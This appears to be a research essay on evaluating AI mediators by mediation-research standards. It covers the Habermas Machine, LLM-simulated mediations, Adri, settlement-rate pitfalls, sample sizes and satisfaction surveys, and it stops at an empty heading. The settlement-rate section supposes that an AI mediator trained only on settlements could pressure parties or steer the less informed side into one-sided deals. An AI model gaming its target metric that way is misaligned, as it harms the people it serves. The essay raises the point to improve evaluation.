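# Judging AI Mediators by the Standards of Mediation Research

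## What mediators do and how AI mediators are scored today

In mediation, a third party with no power to impose a decision helps people in conflict reach their own agreement. Neighbours, divorcing couples, companies and states use it, often because a lawsuit would cost more and take longer. An AI mediator is an AI system that takes in the views of two or more people and proposes or drafts an agreement, or steers them towards one. Some handle disputes over a tenant's withheld deposit or an unpaid bill. Others help a group that disagrees about immigration or the voting age write a statement its members can support.

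Researchers have studied human mediators for more than forty years. They have counted how many disputes settle, asked the parties whether they felt fairly treated, checked whether people did what they promised, and looked at court files months or years later. Tests of AI mediators mostly use a quicker measure called endorsement, which is a participant's rating of, or vote for, a proposed agreement or statement right after seeing it. A good endorsement score is not evidence of how a system would do on the other measures.

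### From referral to signed agreement

A business might prefer a mediator to a court because a company can win a lawsuit and still lose its business partner. 伞, 李 and 马 (2026) give an example in *《商事调解条例》正式实施*, a guide to China's new commercial mediation rules from the law firm Han Kun. Two companies that have traded for years disagree about the quality of one batch of goods, but they have other projects together and don't want to lose them.

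Under the Chinese rules, both companies must agree before mediation can start. Elsewhere, a judge may order it. California generally limits court-ordered mediation to civil cases of up to $75,000, and the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1950* (2026) analysis describes a bill that would let the Los Angeles court test such orders for civil cases of any size. These orders require people to attend, but they can still refuse every offer.

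The parties then usually sign an agreement to mediate, which sets ground rules such as confidentiality and fees. Mediation tends to go through five stages, which *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted from a Harvard handbook on dispute resolution. First, the mediator reviews the dispute so that everyone starts from the same account. Each side then states its position and claims. Next, the mediator gathers information, checks key facts and identifies some options. The parties bargain over these options, and finally the process ends in an agreement or an impasse. During the process, human mediators often hold caucuses, which are private meetings with one party, who may admit things they would not say in front of the other side. Some mediators mainly ask the parties for solutions, while others propose their own.

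If the parties settle, someone writes down who will pay or do what, and by when, and both sides sign. The mediator usually leaves at this point, though the parties still have to carry out what they agreed to.

In a trial, a judge decides the outcome. In arbitration, a private decision-maker does, normally because the parties agreed in a contract to accept that person's ruling. Either way, the losing side gets an outcome it did not choose. In mediation, the parties can choose the time, place and method, anyone can walk out, and a settlement requires both parties' signatures. A mediation can therefore end without a result, so the settlement rate (the share of mediated disputes that end in an agreement) is worth knowing for mediators, while a comparable figure for judges would be close to meaningless.

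### Settling a dispute and writing a shared statement

People use "mediator" for AI systems that do two different jobs. One is to settle a dispute between parties who will owe each other something afterwards. Experimenters have approximated this with a buyer-seller dispute and a decision on how to allocate money to charities. The other is to write a statement that a divided group can support, for instance on whether the state should provide free childcare.

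Measures from mediation research fit settlements better than group statements. A settlement has terms, so researchers can check compliance, meaning whether the parties do what they agreed to. A group statement on childcare doesn't require its endorsers to do anything, at least until a public body adopts it, but researchers can still ask them later whether they stand by it.

People extend results from research on group statements to resolving conflicts. The best-known research of this kind lists contract agreement, conflict resolution and diplomatic negotiation among the possible uses of its system. Some of the same researchers are more careful in a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They observe that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy in a way that agreeing on a text does not. They treat it as an open empirical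 question whether people need such ties to accept and implement a proposal in the long run.

### How the Habermas Machine works

That system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator", because each participant deals with it privately and never talks to the others. One question takes about 15 minutes and goes like this:

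1. Each member of a small group, typically five people, gets five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, going by the opinion that the member wrote.
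4. The program treats these predicted rankings as ballots, holds a simulated election and returns the winner. In the main experiments it repeated steps 2 to 4 several times, so that the group had several statements to look at.
5. The members rate and rank these statements. A real election, under the same voting rule, picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine generates and selects again, this time with the critiques as additional input, and the members rate and rank the revised statements. Finally they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

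Most of the interest lies in the reward model. DeepMind's researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants, which they broke up into pairs: this person, with this opinion, put statement *a* above statement *b*. The model gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and a standard formula (the Bradley-Terry model) turns two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers *a* to *b*) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

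If *a* scores one point more than *b*, the person should prefer *a* about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, so the score is an estimate of how much a given person will agree with a given text.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which counts, for every pair of statements, how many members rank one above the other. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of wins, treating each chain as only as strong as its weakest win. Near-copies of a statement don't split the vote under this method, which matters when a single model has written all the candidates.

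### What the 2024 paper found

The experiments ran in 2023 on versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, while a separate group of 200 was demographically representative of the country. Some later summaries miss this distinction, including *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which describes all 5,734 as a representative sample.

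To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. In each round, the rest of the group saw one statement from the human and one from the machine. The human's text was not critiqued or revised.

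Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.36 times those for the human's. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but the difference in endorsement remained after correcting for length. A group of 155 outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The paper's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" as another gain, but the detailed results support this only in part. The raters thought the machine's text was less likely to express its writer's own opinion, but their ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

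A fine-tuned 2022 model wrote a somewhat more agreeable paragraph than a motivated amateur did, which was an achievement at the time. The result has little bearing on how AI compares with professional mediators, who spend most of their effort on tasks other than writing.

The critiques helped. In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply like whatever they see last, after more work, the researchers ran another experiment in which a machine that had not seen the critiques wrote some of the late statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. An analysis of the texts also suggests that critiques gave dissenters more weight. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised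 ones.

The researchers measured agreement by asking people for their position on each issue before and after all the rounds, then taking the difference between the shares of the group on each side. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an even split scores 0. After AI mediation, this index rose by about eight points on average. In one set of experiments, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge. The AI may not have been essential, though, because in an exploratory analysis the researchers saw similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

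The 200 representative participants attended three weekly one-hour sessions of a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

The ratings all come from the sessions or from just before and after them. The assembly met over three weeks, but each session covered a different three of its nine questions, so the later sessions did not follow up on the earlier ones. The article reports no later survey, so we don't know whether a group that had come eight points closer together by the end of the hour stayed that close.

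Later work has mostly focused on scale and design. Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss how one might mediate among a thousand people by finding common ground within many small groups and then between the groups. *Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf, so that they don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. Asking participants to endorse a text already demands little of them, and this approach demands even less. It also makes it less obvious whose agreement to check later.

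### Approval as the target and as the yardstick

The Habermas Machine is built to optimize the same quantity it is scored on, people's rankings of statements. Its reward model learns from those rankings, and a simulated election selects the statement that is expected to rank best. The experimenters then ask people to rank and rate the statements, and these responses are the main result. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

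It is legitimate to score the machine on participants' approval, even though it chooses texts by predicted approval. The predictions could have been wrong, and the researchers also tested the machine on topics they had kept out of the training data. But success mainly shows that the predictions are good. A system that picks the text with the highest predicted approval out of 16 would be expected to win approval, and the result doesn't measure anything that approval fails to track. The drop in division is more informative because nobody trained the machine to produce it. The surveys after the sessions are also more informative; participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. However, both measures were taken within the same hour as the mediation.

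Approval can mislead by rewarding bland statements. The 2026 essay itself warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to short statements that say little, which everyone can sign because nobody has given anything up. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics and finds that they share a different complaint, that endorsement alone is not enough and people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they contributed. Endorsement ratings also leave out anyone who chose not to take part, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a separate study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was to facilitate it.

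### Tests in which a language model keeps the score

Many tests of AI mediators involve no people in conflict at all. The most elaborate is AgentMediation, the simulation by Chen and colleagues. They took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and had language models play the parties as well as the mediator, which gave them over 14,000 simulated mediations. Four scores describe each outcome:

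- *Success* requires every simulated party to choose "accept" over "uncertain" or "reject" at the end. The success rate is the share of cases in which all of them do.
- *Satisfaction* is each simulated party's own rating on a five-point scale, converted to a range from 0 to 100.
- *Consensus* is another model's estimate, from the full record of the mediation, of how far the parties converged on the key issues.
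- *Litigation risk* is that judge model's estimate of how likely the dispute is to end up in court.

The researchers instructed the simulated parties to follow one of five styles of handling conflict. When all parties in a case followed the same style, the scores were these:

| Style of all parties | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
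| Collaborating | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

The same model played the mediator throughout, but its success rate ranged from 11% to 99% depending on the disputants, who were also played by models. Comparisons of two mediators' success rates should take this into account.

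Accommodating parties nearly always accept, yet they are less satisfied than parties with no set style. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which the parties suppress their own needs to keep the peace. The researchers suspect that this does some harm in the long term. Of the four scores, litigation risk comes closest to measuring durability, which is whether an agreement still holds, and the conflict stays settled, months or years later. But that score is lowest for accommodating parties. If the researchers are right about the long term, the judge model's score does not reflect that harm.

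To check the judge model, law graduates scored 50 cases on each of three measures, and their scores were compared with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.672 for litigation risk, 0.519 for consensus and 0.358 for satisfaction, on which the graduates hardly agreed with one another either (0.344). The figure for litigation risk is respectable, but it shows only that the model and the graduates make similar guesses. Simulated parties cannot sue, so there is no outcome to check those guesses against.

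The simulation looks realistic to lawyers. Real mediations are confidential, so the simulated versions could only be compared with experts' reconstructions of how 20 real disputes might have gone in mediation. On most of the 18 aspects compared, the verdict was usually a tie.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, tested twelve language models on "flame wars", long hostile exchanges between Reddit users. For each of 737 threads, the models had to assess the quarrel and then write a message to calm it. Three language models proposed scoring criteria for each thread, a fourth merged the lists, and human annotators corrected them. Another model then scored the responses out of ten. The tested models' averages ranged from 7.81 to 8.41. The ranking deserves little weight because this range is narrow and the scores came from a single small judge model.

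The study also used a small model to simulate the Reddit users' replies, and none of the people in the original arguments saw the mediation. The researchers conclude that mediation lowered toxicity, though their results table gives no figures for the original threads, and they found that the simulated users stayed about as argumentative as before. The study compared the language models with human mediators only on wording, and the models' messages were longer, denser and much less readable.

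*Robots in the Middle*, an earlier study, used human judges. According to EDRM's *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, GPT-4o and a group of people who were not professional mediators chose an approach and wrote messages for fifty hypothetical disputes. The researchers then scored the messages without knowing who wrote them. Blind scoring removes one source of bias, but the disputes had no actual parties who could accept, refuse or regret anything.

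### AI mediators in real use

Software has settled real disputes for some time. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* describes a single case, in which a trainer claimed about £2,000 in unpaid fees through the English courts' online claims system. The dispute had lasted three months, and the parties settled it in under an hour using Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian negotiation tool.

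Adri, from the American company Dyspute.ai, closely fits the definition of an AI mediator. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reported its relaunch in January 2026. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, each party chats privately with Adri about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like. Adri then immediately makes a non-binding settlement proposal, whereas a human mediator might wait through hours of bargaining first. The parties vote on the proposal and can see each other's votes, but their comments to Adri stay private. They can reject the proposal, get a revised one or make counteroffers, all at their own pace.

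The first version of Dyspute.ai's system ran without human involvement, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person involved. The company now sells the system to mediation providers, who can watch every case and step in when one stalls. Their dashboard shows how each side voted and whether the parties have signed, so a settlement rate would be easy to compute. But the provider would have to ask whether, for example, a landlord then returned a deposit. By mid-2026 the company's pilot projects were only beginning to produce case data, and its founder, Renee Jackson, hoped to have a meaningful amount by the autumn.

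Arbitration bodies have put more effort into AI for arbitration than for mediation. In *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that rest on documents alone. Human arbitrators keep the final decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a simulator that shows one party how such a case might come out, and in May it added a tool that drafts agreements to mediate. These tools may well help people settle, but none of them mediates between two sides.

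Courts are even more cautious. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County announced that it would design and test an online case resolution system with Stanford Law School and the company ODR.com. The partners promise a rigorous evaluation, but they had no results at the announcement and do not describe the system as an AI mediator. In Canada, court-hosted AI mediation for families is a proposal, which a lawyer argued for in CBA National's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026). India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, has said that AI can assist a mediation but cannot replace the mediator (Choudhury, 2026, *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator*).

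Court programmes run by people already publish more than participants' approval of a proposal. Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona surveys participants in its settlement conferences, which are led by temporary judges. In fiscal year 2026, participants called the judge fair and impartial in 98% of responses, called the process helpful in 95%, and reported no pressure from the judge to settle in 88%. An AI mediation provider could ask its users the same three questions now.

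Companies tend to report how many cases they handle. In a paid press release, the Indian firm Jupitice (2026) reported that its "AI-powered" platform had resolved more than 116,000 cases and held over 80,000 hearings, supported by a network of more than 3,000 human arbitrators and conciliators. These totals do not separate the software's work from that of the people. They also do not give a settlement rate, which would require the number of cases that went to mediation and ended without an agreement as well.

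## Counting settlements and choosing a fair comparison

A settlement rate depends on what counts as an agreement and which disputes are included in the total. Changing either can raise or lower the rate substantially, even if the mediation stays the same.

### Which disputes count, and by when

Mediation is now compulsory for small claims in England and Wales. A justice minister, Sackman (2026), reported a year's results in *Mediation*, a written answer to Parliament. Courts referred 81,206 cases between August 2024 and August 2025, 56,268 mediations took place, and 19,536 of them ended in a settlement. Sackman gives the settlement rate as about 35% of mediations, which is equivalent to 24% of referrals. The rate per mediation is fairer to the mediators, who could do nothing about the 25,000 cases that never reached them, but the rate per referral is more useful for planning how many hearings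 the courts will need.

Timing matters even more. Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon, in a 2019 study that Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil* summarises, examined 4,083 civil cases that a court in Washington, DC, had assigned to mediation. Their data yield at least four settlement rates for the same programme:

| Settlements counted | Cases counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At mediation | All cases assigned | 12% |
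| At mediation | Cases that had a session | 29% |
| At mediation or later | Cases that had a session | 77% |
| At any time | All cases assigned | 78% |

The 78% includes the 45% of all cases that settled before mediation. The prospect of a session may have prompted some of those deals, but no mediator worked on them. Using the 77% means crediting mediators with everything that happened up to the trial date.

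A strict definition, by contrast, can leave out settlements that mediation helped bring about. Vander Veen and Mallard (2012), in *Three Years of Court-Connected Small Claims Mediations*, analysed 4,327 cases in British Columbia and counted a settlement only if the parties completed a particular court form at the end of their two-hour session. They point out that many more cases settle within a few weeks, probably with some help from the mediation, so their figures understate its effect.

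Mediation can also end in partial agreement. Two companies may agree on the price of a faulty batch but still dispute who pays for the delay. Most settlement rates would count this as an impasse, though *Mediation Success* (Henderson, 1995) notes that some researchers measure the proportion of issues resolved. An all-or-nothing count misses partial progress that parties value. HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, evaluated its small claims mediation service (HMCTS, 2023), and users said that even failed sessions could leave them with less to argue about.

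These choices are harder when evaluating an AI mediator such as Adri, which lets people reply at their own pace. There is no fixed end of session when settlements can be counted, and a party may stop answering. An evaluator has to set a cut-off date in advance and decide whether an abandoned chat counts as an impasse. Leaving abandoned chats out of the denominator raises the settlement rate by excluding the system's worst cases.

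### Typical rates

Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed 52 studies of court mediation. The rates varied by type of court:

| Type of case | Studies | Most settlement rates | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 10 | 47–78% | 25%, and 84–95% |
| General civil | 27 | 27–63% | 13–22%, and 71–80% |
| Appeals | 15 | 29–47% | 56–76% |

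The appeals row uses a looser definition, since it includes cases that the parties withdrew or dropped before argument. Henderson also cites a study of British labour disputes outside the courts, in which mediation resolved 73% of 104 cases about pay and conditions. Disputes over a principle, such as whether to recognise a union, settled less often.

Almost any AI mediator's settlement rate would fall within one of these ranges, so a rate within them shows little about the mediator's skill. Even within one programme, the rate depends on the cases. In British Columbia, 50% to 60% of claims below $5,000 settled, but only 33% of claims for exactly $25,000, the legal maximum, did. Many of those claimants had probably given up part of a larger and more complicated claim to stay within the limit. The Vancouver office had a lower settlement rate than the other offices, but it also handled larger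 claims, so the difference is not evidence that its mediators were worse.

### Settlements that would have happened anyway

Most lawsuits settle before a verdict, with or without a mediator. A mediator's contribution is the difference between the settlement rate with mediation and the rate the same cases would have had without it. That difference is often small. Wissler found eight studies of general civil cases that made this comparison. In four of them, cases referred to mediation settled somewhat more often or went to trial somewhat less often, and in the other four there was no difference. The results for appeals were better. In most comparisons, cases assigned to mediation were 10% to 20% more likely to end before argument.

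The second difficulty is the selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from which cases entered them. People who agree to mediate are often ready to settle. HMCTS interviewed users who had opted out of its mediation service while it was still voluntary. Some were sure that a judge would agree with them. Others distrusted the other side, or had already made what they thought was a fair offer and been ignored. These people could not lower the service's settlement rate because they never used the service.

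The English figures fit this explanation. In 2019 the service mediated 14% of the cases on the small claims track and settled 61% of those. In 2021 it mediated 22% and settled 55%. Under compulsory mediation the settlement rate was 35%. Other things changed over those years too, so the figures don't prove the explanation, but the fall in the settlement rate doesn't show that the mediators had become less skilled.

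Selection can also make mediation look worse than it is. In a study of courts in Lake County, Indiana, mediated cases took more than twice as long to finish as the rest, because the easy cases had ended before anyone considered mediation. Once the researcher removed uncontested and easily settled cases, the mediated ones finished about four months sooner. Both kinds of selection can occur at once. Resolution Systems Institute describes a voluntary divorce programme in which 80% of mediated cases settled out of court, against 53% of the others, even though the mediated cases were more complex and the couples more bitter. But those couples had also agreed to talk, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much the mediator contributed.

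Willingness doesn't always matter this much. Wissler reports two studies of small claims cases in which cases ordered into mediation settled as often as voluntary ones. Of four studies of general civil cases, two found no difference and two found a higher settlement rate for volunteers. An evaluator can't assume that the selection effect is large, but can't rule out a large effect without a comparison group.

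### Randomised, matched and uncontrolled studies

Random assignment is the best remedy because chance decides which disputes get a mediator, so willing parties end up in both groups. Researchers then have to compare everyone assigned to mediation with everyone assigned to the alternative, including people who never turned up. In Anderson and Pi's 2004 evaluation of pilot programmes in five California courts, some courts assigned cases at random, but only 6,320 of the 23,792 eligible larger cases across all five went through mediation. Comparing those 6,320 with the rest would have reintroduced selection bias. Anderson and Pi instead compared all the cases in each group and found that the programmes had reduced the trial rate by 24% to 30% in San Diego and Los Angeles. This method understates mediation's effect on the people who attend, because most of the mediation group never met a mediator,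 but it gives a court a fair estimate of the effect of offering the programme.

In a matched study, researchers pair each mediated case with a similar one that had no mediator. Resolution Systems Institute lists an Ontario study that compared 1,460 referred cases with a matched group. Researchers can match on anything in the court file, such as the type and size of the claim. But the file doesn't record how much each side wants the dispute to end, which probably matters most.

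Before-and-after comparisons are weaker still. HMCTS compared claims from the five weeks before and the five weeks after it began enrolling people in mediation unless they opted out. Referrals rose from 17% to 21% of claims, and the settlement rate at mediation did not change. But the agency also rewrote its explanation of mediation at the same time, and treats the findings as only indicative.

A study in Maryland used an inexpensive design that AI providers could copy. Volunteer mediators were at the courthouse only on certain days, so the researcher took her comparison cases from the same court lists on days when no mediator was there. Whether people were offered mediation depended on the day their case was scheduled, which is nearly as good as random assignment, provided that the court doesn't schedule different kinds of cases on different days. A provider could turn its AI mediator on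 in some weeks and off in others.

Many studies are uncontrolled, meaning they have no comparison group. Only ten of the 52 studies in Wissler's review assigned cases more or less at random. The British Columbia study is uncontrolled, so it can show which kinds of claim settle most often but not whether mediation helped them settle.

### What the Canadian meta-analysis found

*The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* (Lawrence, Nugent and Scarfone, 2007), published by the Department of Justice Canada, is the most directly relevant meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. From more than 250 sources, Lawrence and colleagues kept 26 publications covering 37 programmes or sites. Most of the other sources lacked an adequate comparison group. The disputes concerned contracts and civil wrongs such as personal injury, not family or criminal matters,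 and two-thirds of the programmes were American.

Their effect measure is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether a dispute went to mediation and whether it settled. Suppose that *a* mediated cases settle and *b* do not, while *c* comparison cases settle and *d* do not. Then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A φ of 0 means that mediation made no difference, and a φ of 1 means that every mediated case settled and no other case did. If 56 of 100 mediated cases settle and 45 of 100 others do, φ is 0.11. Lawrence and colleagues would describe this as an 11% improvement, and φ does roughly equal the gap in percentage points when the groups are the same size and the settlement rates are near 50%. It doesn't when the rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, settlement rates of 95% and 89% also give a φ of 0.11, although the gap is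 only six points.

| Outcome | Average φ | Programmes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case settled | +.11 | 20 | .05 to .17 |
| Process seen as fair | +.14 | 10 | .04 to .24 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | +.10 | 15 | .04 to .16 |
| Satisfied with the process | +.13 | 11 | .03 to .24 |
| Compliance, as participants saw it | +.16 | 5 | .06 to .26 |
| Long-term satisfaction | +.15 | 1 | none |

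Mediation does modestly better in every row. The evidence is weaker in the lower rows, which cover the outcomes a person with a signed agreement would care about most. The compliance figure comes from asking people whether they thought the agreement was being carried out, or would be, rather than from payment records. The long-term figure comes from a single programme, and Lawrence and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion from it. Their inclusion rules may partly explain the weaker evidence, because a study had to report on satisfaction, fairness or cost. Studies that checked only whether people paid would have been excluded.

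The appendix breaks down the settlement effect by study design. Ten randomised programmes average +.12, reassuringly close to the overall figure. Six matched comparisons average +.06 and four simple comparisons +.16, but neither average is distinguishable from zero. Voluntary programmes show a larger effect than court-ordered ones (+.14 against +.08), as one would expect if parties who choose mediation are more likely to settle anyway.

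The appendix also splits the settlement effect by comparison group. Lawrence and colleagues consider the best comparison to be cases that were eligible for mediation but were litigated instead. Against those cases, the effect is +.02, based on eight comparisons, and could easily be zero. Much of the +.11 may therefore come from the other comparison groups, though the numbers are too small to settle this. This matters for claims that an AI mediator matches human ones, because the human advantage on this measure is itself uncertain.

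### How many disputes a test needs

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, ran a simulated buyer-seller dispute in which 26 of 55 cases ended in impasse with an AI mediator (47.3%), 29 of 50 with a novice human mediator (58.0%), and 32 of 59 with no mediator (54.2%). The AI's impasse rate was almost 11 points lower than the novice human mediators'. That reduction would be useful if it were real, but small experiments can't detect differences of this size.

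The usual formula for the number of disputes needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two impasse rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no true difference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Putting in the numbers:

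n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.473 × 0.527 + 0.580 × 0.420) / (0.107)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.493 / 0.01145 ≈ 338

The test needs about 340 disputes per group, and the experiment had 50 to 59. If the true gap were 10.7 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from an AI advantage of about 30 points to a disadvantage of about 8. Hale and Gratch say that they could not show an effect on impasse rates. The experiment was too small to tell the AI and the humans apart on this measure, so the result is not evidence that they were equally good.

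The formula squares the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many disputes. Adding disputes is expensive with paid participants, but not for a court. The English small claims service handles more than a thousand mediations in an average week, so it could gather 680 disputes for a two-group trial in less than a week.

Hale and Gratch's results also show why the comparison must come from the same experiment. With the AI mediator, 47.3% of their disputes ended in impasse, compared with more than half without a mediator. In earlier research where people played both sides of this dispute, about one in five ended in impasse. That lower rate is not a fair baseline for the AI mediator because Hale and Gratch used a language model as the buyer.

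### What a settlement rate is good for

Counting settlements is quick and inexpensive, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Courts need the count for planning. Before introducing compulsory mediation, the British government estimated that it would cut small claims hearings by 15% to 55% and free 1,400 to 5,200 days of court time a year.

Researchers can also use the settlement rate to compare mediators who handle the same kind of case. The British Columbia programme assigned mediators by availability and location alone, which limits selection bias. Of the factors Vander Veen and Mallard examined there, the mediator's identity was the best predictor of settlement, but still a weak one. Henderson analysed more than 500 construction mediations and concluded that the process mattered more than the mediator's characteristics or skills. For an AI mediator, the rate may be most useful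 for tracking performance across software updates while the cases stay the same, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to read the transcripts.

The settlement rate is a dangerous target because a programme can raise it in several ways that don't help the parties. The easiest is to turn away difficult cases. Vander Veen and Mallard suggest that their programme could consider limiting claims to, say, $20,000 each. There may be good reasons for a limit, but it would raise the settlement rate even if the remaining sessions went exactly as before.

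Mediators can also get more settlements by pressing people to settle. In all three studies that Wissler found on the question, mediators who were more active and gave their views of the case got more settlements. In the one study in which researchers also asked litigants how they felt, those whose mediator had recommended a particular settlement were more likely to feel pressured and less likely to call the process fair.

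A mediator can also take advantage of what a party doesn't know. The average settlement in the English service was a little over half the amount claimed. That may be sensible, since claims can be inflated and trials can be lost. Wissler also reports that small claims plaintiffs were more likely to get at least some money in mediation than at trial. But HMCTS found that some people had no idea what to settle for and looked to the mediator for guidance, which mediators are not allowed to give. The agency warns that this favours whichever side has legal advice or experience. A mediator who wanted more settlements could nudge the less informed side towards the other's figure, and the resulting agreement would count the same as a fair one.

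Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties reached a deal, and the amount also depended on how much value the deal created for both sides. A developer who trained an AI mediator on settlements alone would ignore that value, and would reward the mediator for pressuring the parties or arranging a one-sided deal as long as they settled.

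## Asking participants whether they are satisfied and were treated fairly

A case counts as settled whether the parties signed the agreement gladly or just to get out of the room. The quickest way to find out which is to ask them. Court programmes often do this with a questionnaire at the end of a session, though how informative the answers are depends on the questions.

### What a satisfaction score mixes together

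Suppose a tenant gets back £300 of a £900 deposit after an hour of mediation. The tenant may think the amount was poor, the process was quick, the mediator was polite but pushy, and the landlord never listened. If the only question is "How satisfied were you?", the tenant has to average all of this into one number. A better questionnaire has separate questions about the terms, the process and the mediator, and about whether the process was fair, whether the person felt heard, and whether anyone pressed them to settle.

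Participants' answers about pressure to settle, satisfaction and fairness don't always agree, so an evaluator who asks only about pressure can miss differences in the other two. Resolution Systems Institute summarises two studies, one of small claims and one of larger civil cases, that compared people whom courts had ordered to mediate with people who had chosen to. Those ordered to mediate felt no more pressure to settle than the volunteers, but fewer of them were satisfied or thought the process was fair.

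Procedural justice is the parties' sense that they were heard and treated fairly, whatever the outcome. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, so the tenant could think £300 was a fair amount and still resent how the mediator arrived at it. Some researchers also separate interpersonal justice, which is about respect, from informational justice, which is about whether anyone explained the procedure properly. Informational justice deserves attention with an AI mediator because users may have little idea how it came up with its proposal.

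### The Subjective Value Inventory

Negotiation researchers have a standard questionnaire for these feelings, the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?* (2006). They started by asking 103 students, members of the public and working negotiators what had mattered to them in their own negotiations. Half of these people did not mention the tangible terms at all. The researchers sorted the answers into 20 categories, and negotiation theorists then grouped the categories by similarity, which produced four kinds of feeling. The final questionnaire has four questions on each, with answers from 1 to 7:

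| Feelings about | Two of the four questions |
|---|---|
| The terms | "Did you feel like you forfeited or 'lost' in this negotiation?" Also, how satisfied are you with your own outcome? |
| The self | "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" Also, did you lose face? |
| The process | "Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns?" Also, was the process fair? |
| The relationship | "Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)?" Also, is there now a good foundation for a future relationship? |

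The four scores overlap. Feelings about the process and the relationship correlate at .83, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together, and feelings about the process and the terms correlate at .70. People who like a deal tend to call the process fair, but the correlation doesn't show whether liking the deal makes the process seem fair or feeling well treated makes people like the deal.

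People are poor judges of the deal itself. Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate in pairs over recycling equipment. The exercise awards points for every term, so the researchers knew exactly how well each student had done. Students' feelings about the terms correlated with their points at only .25, so the points accounted for about 6% of the variation in those feelings. The other three scores had no significant relationship with the points. Negotiators outside a classroom know even less, because they almost never find out what else the other side would have accepted.

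The inventory needs some changes before it can be used to evaluate a mediator. It is designed for people who negotiate directly, so it asks whether the *counterpart* listened. Users of Adri or the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, so many might reasonably tick "not applicable". An evaluator should therefore ask about the mediator and the other party separately. A tenant might feel that the AI understood everything and the landlord understood nothing, which matters because the landlord has to return the deposit.

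### Why the scores are usually high

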